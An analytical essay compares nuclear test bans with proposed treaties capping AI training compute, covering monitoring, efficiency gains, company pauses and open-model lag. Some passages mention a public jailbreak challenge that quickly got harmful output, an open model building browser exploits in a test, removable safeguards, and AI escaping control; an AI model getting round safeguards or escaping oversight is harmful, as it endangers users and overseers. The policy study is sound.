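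The norm against testing has still had some effect of its own. India has not tested since 1998 despite real doubts about its thermonuclear weapon, and China has expanded its arsenal without openly testing again. Fear of political backlash and of helping rivals can apparently hold back a state that would benefit moderately from testing. But nobody has seen these concerns restrain a major power whose leaders believed they needed to test.

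The moratorium is therefore likely to weaken if going without tests becomes harder, for instance because the laboratories find a fault they cannot repair or the military asks for a weapon unlike any already tested. Neither is publicly known to have happened in the United States. The more immediate danger is that a president will order a test for political reasons, even though his own officials have told Congress that the warheads do not need one.

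## Arguments for and against test bans as a model for limiting AI

The halt in nuclear testing has lasted mainly because the leading powers had little left to gain from tests. AI companies and their governments expect to gain a great deal from stronger models, so it isn't obvious that test bans are a useful model for limiting AI. Several writers have nonetheless drawn on nuclear treaties in proposing such limits, and others have argued that the comparison fails.

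### What writers on AI take from nuclear treaties

Most comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons concern inspections or the spread of weapons, not test bans. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an equivalent of the American agency that regulates nuclear power plants. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, takes the principle "trust but verify" from nuclear diplomacy. Miotti founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people.

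The most detailed proposal to cite test bans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The proposal's draft treaty borrows its preamble from the NPT and its short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The paper cites the TTBT as a precedent for a numerical cap. It mentions the LTBT in a footnote, and again as an example of a treaty that left out what monitors could not detect.

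The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) is a weak precedent for capping AI capability. Scher and colleagues say it "at least somewhat" hindered the development of larger warheads, but the United States later fielded warheads with two or three times the yield it could legally test. They do acknowledge in their draft that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

None of these writers argues that a test ban held weapons near a level already tested and that a capability cap could do the same for AI, keeping it near a level already public. That closer comparison is an inference from the nuclear record, and the case for an AI treaty does not depend on it.

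### The case for limiting training

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The draft's central rule is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. The draft therefore limits compute as a proxy for capability, much as the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited explosive yield as a proxy for weapon sophistication.

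| Training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

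The ceiling is low enough that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by the middle of 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will get more out of the same amount. To slow such improvements, the draft also restricts research into training methods and more efficient chips. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what navies already had, so they had to scrap dozens of large warships.

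Supporters of such a treaty argue that the most dangerous AI does not exist yet and that building it will take a large, visible effort. They conclude that governments can reduce the danger by limiting that effort, even though weaker models are already public.

Recent forecasts support the claim that the greatest danger lies ahead, and suggest it may be close. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun human control. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect that, unless someone deliberately slows down, AI research will be automated in 2027 to the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI.

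The effort to build advanced AI is visible today. Miotti notes that the most advanced AI chips come almost entirely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The data centres that train leading models use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one such data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

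Scher and colleagues also think governments cannot feasibly stop people from using models whose parameters are already public, but could stop anyone from greatly improving those models through further training. The case for using a test ban to limit new nuclear powers is similar, since they might build a simple fission bomb regardless but would need large explosions to go much further.

The comparison is less close for the leaders. By 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had thermonuclear weapons, and a complete test ban would have let them keep those. An AI cap is meant to stop everyone before the most dangerous step. The nearest nuclear counterpart to that step is third-generation weapons, which nobody built, but governments had shown little interest in them even while testing was legal, whereas there is clearly demand for stronger AI.

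The argument also depends on acting early enough. Scher and colleagues explain that once existing models can do much of the work of AI research, monitors will have to watch how people use models as well as how they train new ones, which would be far more intrusive. In August 2025 they did not think models had clearly reached that point. By November 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. A treaty that monitored only training would probably no longer be enough.

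### Whether monitors could see a forbidden training run

Seismometers can detect a large nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away. A training run produces no such signal, and the chips used for it can also serve customers or analyse intelligence. Klyman and Piliero agree that AI depends on scarce physical inputs, as bombs depend on plutonium or enriched uranium. But they see no line in AI like the one between a power reactor and a bomb programme, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

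Negotiators faced a similar problem with civil nuclear explosions and settled it by classifying each explosion by its location. The draft AI treaty also relies on location. It would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, to be moved into a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors could measure power use there, rerun a sample of the declared work, or have the chips connected by cables fast enough to run finished models but too slow to train new ones.

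Mian thought that limits on plutonium and enriched uranium restrain nuclear states more than a test ban does. Governments could similarly control the chips used for AI, as well as AI development itself, because the supply of chips is concentrated. Comparing AI development only with nuclear explosions therefore understates what monitors could do.

The low ceiling would still be difficult to police. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years, or 730 days, to reach 10²⁴. The number of chips needed to reach the ceiling in 90 days is therefore:

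16 × 730 ÷ 90 ≈ 130

At 2025 prices, 130 chips cost about $4 million. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find. Reaching a ceiling a hundred times higher in the same 90 days would take about 13,000 chips. Intelligence agencies could probably find that many, but the higher ceiling would also permit much stronger models. Test ban negotiators similarly had to choose between banning every explosion and setting a limit that instruments could check.

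The best reply is that a training run slightly over the limit would be hard to detect but would gain a cheat little, since developers have already published models trained with several times as much compute. A run large enough to be dangerous would need many more chips. Nuclear tests with yields of a few tons are likewise hard to detect but teach designers little about new strategic weapons. The reply is no longer convincing if better methods make small runs dangerous.

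Monitors have to detect a forbidden AI training run sooner than a nuclear test. A state developing a new warhead usually needs several explosions, so monitors who miss one may catch the next, whereas a single successful training run produces a finished model. Daley points out that finding a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model gives governments information but no warning. But large runs take weeks or months, so continuous monitoring might catch one in progress where occasional inspections would not.

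### What monitoring gives away

Seismic stations can detect a test from outside a country while revealing almost nothing about the weapon's design. Monitors of an AI treaty would need much closer access. Daley argues that better monitoring may also expose more secrets, which can make an agreement harder to reach.

The argument builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who say arms control is rare because openness conflicts with security. States need to see enough to trust each other, but an inspector may also discover weaknesses to exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this problem is harder to solve for some technologies than others. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has few other uses, while a fermentation tank might produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and may be in a factory full of commercial secrets.

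Daley places AI between these cases. A large training cluster is easy to spot, but an inspector who checks how its chips are connected and used could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Monitors could also combine apparently harmless records with satellite images and hiring data, and analyse them again later with better AI. A government that fears this will release less information, which will make its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then use that uncertainty to demand even more intrusive checks.

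Daley recommends designing monitoring systems that can confirm compliance while revealing little else, and letting the inspected country check the data they collect. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody knows whether the approach would work against a hostile state. The joint experiment of 1988 is somewhat encouraging because the superpowers measured each other's explosions at close range without, in Reagan's view, intruding on secrets.

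A cap may also expose fewer secrets than the arrangement Daley analyses, in which the United States and China would keep training large models but declare and monitor them. If both had stopped such training, inspectors would mainly need to confirm that it was not happening, which they could do without reading the code for a company's most advanced model. They would still see something of the military and intelligence work done on the same chips. To address that concern, the draft treaty proposes more automation and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but those are also the sites where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project.

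The United States or China could also block a short-notice inspection of its own territory. The draft allows up to 20 of these inspections a year in each country but requires the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members would be those two countries. Spring complained of a similar veto over responses to cheating on the CTBT. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own verification, using their intelligence agencies and everything the treaty's technical staff collect. It also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

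Daley's argument is strongest against a treaty that depends on detailed knowledge of what each company is doing. It suggests that a simple rule outsiders can easily check may be more useful than a precise one, but it does not show that limits are impossible.

### The cost of restraint

Nuclear explosions had few civil uses, and weapon designers eventually ran out of military reasons to make bigger bombs. Klyman and Piliero say AI is distinctive partly because it is general-purpose and its advantages do not level off. Private companies also do most AI development. In 2023, firms worldwide built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two.

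The test halt has lasted mainly because the United States stopped testing when another explosion was worth little to it, and then paid its laboratories generously to maintain the existing weapons. The strongest objection to the comparison is that an AI cap would stop companies from making their next and most valuable product, and no government has a comparable way to compensate them. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

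Supporters can reply that the treaty would leave existing models in use and encourage narrower systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. Only members could readily buy advanced chips, so joining would bring an economic benefit as well as a cost. They also think that avoiding a catastrophe is worth far more than the lost income. That may be right, but governments would have to accept a large, certain cost to avoid a disputed risk.

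Exceptions for useful AI systems would need close supervision. The CTBT avoided this difficulty by banning civil nuclear explosions along with weapon tests. A treaty that allowed very large training runs for medicine would have to ensure that the resulting models were not also good at general reasoning or AI research.

Klyman and Piliero also mention a political difficulty. Nuclear governance followed the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they hope that AI regulation will not need a similar disaster. Public support for test bans came largely from fear of fallout, a harm the tests themselves caused, whereas a training run does no visible harm to people nearby. Miotti answers that concern about superintelligence is already broad. The Americans who have called for a ban include Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More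 than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of the danger of extinction.

Klyman and Piliero would concentrate on norms for using the technology instead of limits on the technology itself. They cite Barack Obama and Xi Jinping's 2015 promise not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and the American-Soviet agreement that governed the behaviour of warships. Such norms could reduce deliberate misuse. They would do less about a system that its own developers could not control, the danger that most worries Miotti and MIRI. Klyman and Piliero also believe that little can be done to stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it. That is a good reason to act before training, and they accept that governments might control who can build the most advanced models.

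### The prospect of a decisive lead

By 1963 each superpower could do terrible damage to the other, and Kennedy believed that the enormous test series of the previous two years had not changed the balance much. Neither side had much reason to think that a few more tests would win the Cold War. Daley warns that AI may be different because being first could bring a lasting monopoly of power. In that case the leader would have little reason to give up its advantage, and rivals might have no shared interest in an agreement.

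Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty. They argue that nobody would win a race to superintelligence, because the first country to build it would lose control of it. Miotti similarly says that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building such a system. If governments believed this, they would have a stronger reason for restraint than the superpowers had in 1963.

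But a government that expected to control superintelligence could oppose a cap because of the same forecasts. A country that was behind might also object, since its rivals would keep the models they had already trained. McCone objected to a full test ban in 1963 partly because it would have preserved the Soviet lead in very large warheads.

Daley thinks cooperation is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A leader only six months ahead cannot count on a monopoly, though it may still hope that progress speeds up enough to give it one.

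The draft treaty tries to deter a secret race through enforcement. MIRI's *Summary* explains that members could respond with trade restrictions and, as a last resort, with narrow cyber or military attacks on a site where someone was developing superintelligence. No test ban treaty authorises anything like this. The threat might deter cheating, but it would also make a mistake more harmful. Outside experts still cannot tell whether China held a small nuclear test in June 2020, and similar doubt about a data centre would be far more dangerous if one side thought the treaty entitled it to attack.

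### When a limit should end

Test bans are meant to be permanent, so their negotiators never had to define when testing could safely resume. Most proposals to limit AI are meant to be temporary, because their supporters want the benefits of advanced AI once it is safe. Supporters of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) hoped governments would gradually lower its ceiling to zero, whereas supporters of an AI cap would expect it to rise.

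Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer, but did not include the test bans. None of those treaties states the conditions under which its purpose is fulfilled and it should end. They mainly set out how a country can leave early.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their limits after researchers had solved alignment problems for years and experts agreed on how to make superintelligence safe. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The draft also mentions strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored development project. These conditions describe the right goal, but governments could argue indefinitely over whether anyone had met them.

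A condition that is easier to measure might not show that a system is safe. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, in which no single tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have lifted its limits too soon. Companies would also have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of any condition, whether or not their systems were safe.

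Finke therefore recommends a fixed five-year period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Members would then vote on the organisation's proposal. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

This gives governments time to learn before they commit, but it strengthens the position of any member that wants the limit to lapse. Finke also recognises that developers who expected a limit to expire could spend its final years preparing. The Soviet Union evidently prepared during the testing halt that began in 1958, and was ready for a large series of atmospheric tests as soon as it resumed testing in September 1961.

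The rules for leaving early matter for the same reason. Finke proposes four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a large AI data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI would require twelve months, during which the departing state would have to cooperate with measures to ensure that it left without the capacity to build superintelligence. The longer period protects the other members better, but a government might hesitate to sign a treaty so hard to leave. The nuclear testing moratoria have lasted even though governments can leave them at will.

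### Pauses by a single company

The nuclear moratoria began as decisions by individual governments, which raises the question of whether AI companies could start the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes legislation and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

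Amodei does not want a complete pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not get there first. But Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment first and was not responding to an incident. He calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

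The six-week delay may matter a good deal to one company's position in the AI race, but it will probably do much less to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

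Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that would make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
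|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they do not independently confirm each other. They assume that the waiting period applies repeatedly as models improve, so short waits can add up to a longer delay. Gould and Bostock explain that the total delay is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock estimate that even the wait he proposes for the law would gain only about four months.

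Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it fits the view that these measures cost the company little.

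The leading powers also gave up little under the test moratoria, but the moratoria stopped all testing and other governments could match them. The Soviet Union and then the United States stopped testing before negotiations on the CTBT began in 1994. Lifland wants a similar order for AI. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

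The 1958 testing halt shows the risk in that plan, since it ended in less than three years without a treaty. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also doubted that companies or countries would slow down on their own under competitive pressure. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

A company's rivals would also need a way to check that it was keeping its promise. Seismic stations can usually detect large nuclear tests, but outsiders cannot easily see which model Anthropic's researchers are using. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as its employees, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every leading company. Such evaluators could make a waiting period credible to competitors in the United States. Chinese companies would have little reason to rely on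 them unless those companies, or a government they trusted, had their own evaluators inside the company being checked.

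## Whether a training limit holds AI capability down while public models improve

A limit on training compute restricts how much arithmetic developers may use to train a model, in the hope of restricting what the model can do. This works only while the same amount of compute yields about the same capability each year. But developers get more capability from the same compute every year, and the best public models are only months behind the best private ones.

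### Yield and training compute as proxies

The 150-kiloton ceiling of 1974 was a poor proxy limit because it was too high from the start. A ceiling near one kiloton would have tightly constrained weapon designers then and would still do so today. Their computers have improved enormously since 1974, but nobody is known to have found a way to show that a new thermonuclear weapon works with an explosion of a few tons. How much designers can learn from a test of a given size depends mostly on physics, so it changes slowly.

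The relation between training compute and capability changes much faster. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute. The newer one, gpt-oss-20b, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A compute limit would treat the two alike.

Better training methods and better data both reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers usually express this reduction as the factor by which the required compute falls each year, here called g. If g is 3, a developer needs a third as much compute next year for the same result.

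### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose that governments fix a limit C and g stays constant. After t years, the largest permitted run would produce a model as capable as an unrestricted run today of

C × gᵗ

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets C at 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times larger, so a developer who keeps to the limit will match it when gᵗ reaches 100:

t = log 100 ÷ log g

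With g at 3, this takes 2 ÷ 0.477, or about 4.2 years. With g at 10, it takes 2 years.

Older estimates of g are mostly near 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several, including an Epoch AI finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, and a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Epoch AI post argues for a higher figure, partly because the older estimates don't fully capture improvements in the later stages of training. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that g is between 2 and 50, though he admits that these numbers could easily shift from one day to the next.

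MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate. It takes models from 2023 to 2025, finds those that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and measures how fast the compute needed for each level fell. One way of averaging the results gives a 16× reduction per year, and another gives 60×. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20×.

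| Estimate of g | Central figure | Time for a 10²⁴ run to match a 10²⁶ run | Time at the ends of the 80 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older studies of pretraining | 3 | 4.2 years | No range given |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4 | 3.3 years | No range given |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 (range 2 to 50) | 2 years | 6.6 years to 14 months |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20 (range 2 to 200) | 1.5 years | 6.6 years to 10 months |

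MIRI's figure describes catching up, so it is the right measure for a developer trying to match existing 10²⁶ models from below the limit. Going beyond every existing model may be slower, since there is no stronger model to learn from.

The uncertainty would cause political trouble. American officials argued for years over Soviet yields that were uncertain by a factor of about 2.5, whereas Epoch AI's range for g covers a factor of 25 for a single year. Governments could cite respectable evidence for a low value of g to justify a looser limit, or for a high value to justify a stricter one.

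### Where the efficiency comes from

If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, it would improve a millionfold in six years, roughly the time between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's author finds it hard to believe that new algorithms alone made that much difference. The post offers two other explanations, better data and larger training runs, and both affect how a training limit would work.

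Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the first explanation by training small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is far below 10 times a year, but the experiment covered only pretraining with public methods, at a hundred-thousandth of the proposed compute limit.

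Developers can also get data from other models through distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. If a treaty leaves strong models in circulation, developers can still distil from them. Distillation resembles copying a tested warhead, since it mainly helps a follower approach what someone else has already built.

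The second explanation is more encouraging for a limit. Some improvements barely help small training runs but greatly help large ones. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, though no one ran the experiment anywhere near that size.

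Some of the measured gain in efficiency therefore came from companies training larger models, which a limit would stop. This suggests g would be lower under a cap than it has been recently. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the effect but thinks it barely distorts the companies' own estimates, because they probably measure progress every few months and their training runs don't grow much in that time.

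### Why the draft treaty restricts research

A lower g would only delay the problem. Finke says that a compute ceiling, even one below what developers commonly use, does not pause AI development, because data and algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues likewise expect models trained at their limit to become more capable, perhaps much more capable, before a treaty could take effect. They therefore want to restrict the research that produces the gains.

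Governments could instead lower the limit each year to cancel out the improvement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel do this using capability tests. The panel could lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than before. The paper notes that the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full vote of Parliament.

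But a falling limit would soon become very hard to enforce. About 130 H100 chips can carry out 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. If g is 10, governments would have to cut the limit to 10²³ after one year, and 13 chips could reach that in 90 days. The draft treaty lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities, so a forbidden run could then be done on a cluster that nobody had to declare. If g is 3, the same problem would arise after about two years.

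Restricting research is thus partly a way to keep the compute limit high enough for inspectors to check. But violations of the research restrictions would be hard to detect, because a better training method does not show up in satellite photographs or electricity bills. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other sources. If Patel and Han are right that most of the gains come from data, the restrictions would also have to cover work on data.

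If governments also planned to raise the limit as AI became safer, they would need to keep those increases separate from any correction for efficiency. If training efficiency improved tenfold every year (g = 10), a fixed limit would have the same effect as one that rose tenfold every year without efficiency gains.

### What the latest loss figures show

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI released in November 2026, gives unusual evidence about the pace of progress. It reports the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use pretraining loss in shared safety standards.

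Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio could be from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

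This does not mean that g is seven times higher, because loss falls when a company uses more compute as well as when it uses compute more efficiently, and the published trend does not separate the two. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused compute at once. If so, some of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up.

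Techkoll reports two other facts that support caution. Neither METR's capability index nor Epoch AI's shows a similar break in trend, and Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly. The calculation above assumes that g will stay constant. The figures are a good reason to doubt that, but they do not give a new value for g.

Governments could also limit loss instead of compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes Pachocki's idea as a series of common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A loss limit would account for more efficient pretraining, which a compute limit misses. But outsiders cannot measure loss from a distance the way seismologists measure the yield of a nuclear test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares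 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that differences in data and in how models split up text make scores hard to compare between companies.

### Capability gained after pretraining

A more basic objection is that loss leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's figures that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later training.

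A limit on total training compute covers reinforcement learning, but developers can still move compute to the stages of training where it improves a model most. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 advanced the state of the art with less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had put more compute into the later stages. Those stages had previously used a small share of the total, and expanding them brought very large gains.

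The draft treaty partly addresses this by limiting further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP, which is still a useful amount for someone who starts with a strong public model. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to use the wait to find better training methods.

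Developers can also improve results without training by letting a model work on a problem for longer. Daley points out that this can add "genuinely new capabilities absent a new training run", and concludes that training compute is reasonable to monitor for now but is not a permanent proxy. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

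Test bans left a similar gap by not restricting missiles. A better missile does not make the warhead more sophisticated, but more computation can let the same AI model solve problems it could not solve before.

### How far public models lag behind

Public models have come close to the level of the leading companies' models. The main estimates for 2026 show that the gap depends on what researchers measure. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by a British government institute, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) compares models on a general index. The rest come from Epoch AI, including two in its *Open-weight models*.

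| What was measured | When | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI's index | January to May | 4 months on average |
| General capability, a different index, one model (GLM-5.2) | June | 3.4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, British institute | August | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning, Epoch AI | September | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, Epoch AI | October | 6 to 7 months |

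The shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Tuning models to well-known tests would produce such a difference. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and OpenAI's loss figures include an internal model ahead of any it sells.

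Even so, open models are already highly capable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, for valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

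### Limits above and below the public floor

Other public models besides DeepSeek-V3 exceed the proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models came out in 2025, and the best open models of late 2026 are much more capable.

A training limit set below the level of existing public models would halt new large-scale training but leave those models in circulation. For some time, the strongest models would be those finished before the treaty, and a new model trained within the limit would be worse than one anybody could download.

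A cap above the floor, at 10²⁶ FLOP for example, would restrict only the few companies able to train at that scale. Everyone else, including developers of open models, could keep improving until they reached the cap too. With a lag of four to ten months, open-model developers might get there within a year if they had enough chips. The leading companies would then have lost most of their advantage, and the public would have models nearly as strong as the strongest that governments had meant to allow.

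The halt resembles the CTBT, which forbids even crude tests but leaves advanced arsenals in place, while the cap resembles the TTBT. A halt would therefore restrain much more, but it would also require far more people to stop their work, including university researchers and small companies that pose little danger by themselves.

The public floor can still rise during a halt. A permitted run could match the 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of gpt-oss-120B after about a year and a half if g is 3, or about eight months if g is 10. The floor could also rise suddenly if someone published or stole the weights of a stronger private model that predated the treaty. Governments would have to guard those weights much as they guard warheads, although a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place.

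Delaying a limit on AI training also does more harm than delaying a nuclear test ban did. A government that signed a test ban a year late let its rivals learn from another year of tests, but most of the results stayed secret. Another year of unrestricted AI development adds another generation of public models that anyone can keep.

### Chips compared with nuclear material

Designing a basic fission bomb is much easier than getting the nuclear material for it, and the scarcity of that material has done much to keep nuclear weapons rare, whatever test bans contributed. Open-weight models have no equivalent gap between the design and the working product, because anyone who has the weights can run them on suitable hardware. Chips are the nearest thing to a scarce material. They restrict who can train large models and how many copies of an existing model someone can run at once, but they do much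 less to stop a person with modest means from running one copy or renting the use of it.

The supply of chips is concentrated, which helps governments enforce a limit. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But new capacity is doubling every nine months, and states have never produced plutonium for sale in a similar way. Unlike the material in a bomb, a chip can also be reused to train another model.

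Smuggling shows that the controls let many chips through. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, $3 billion would buy about 96,000, more than 700 times the number needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. A nuclear inspectorate that missed material on that scale would have failed completely.

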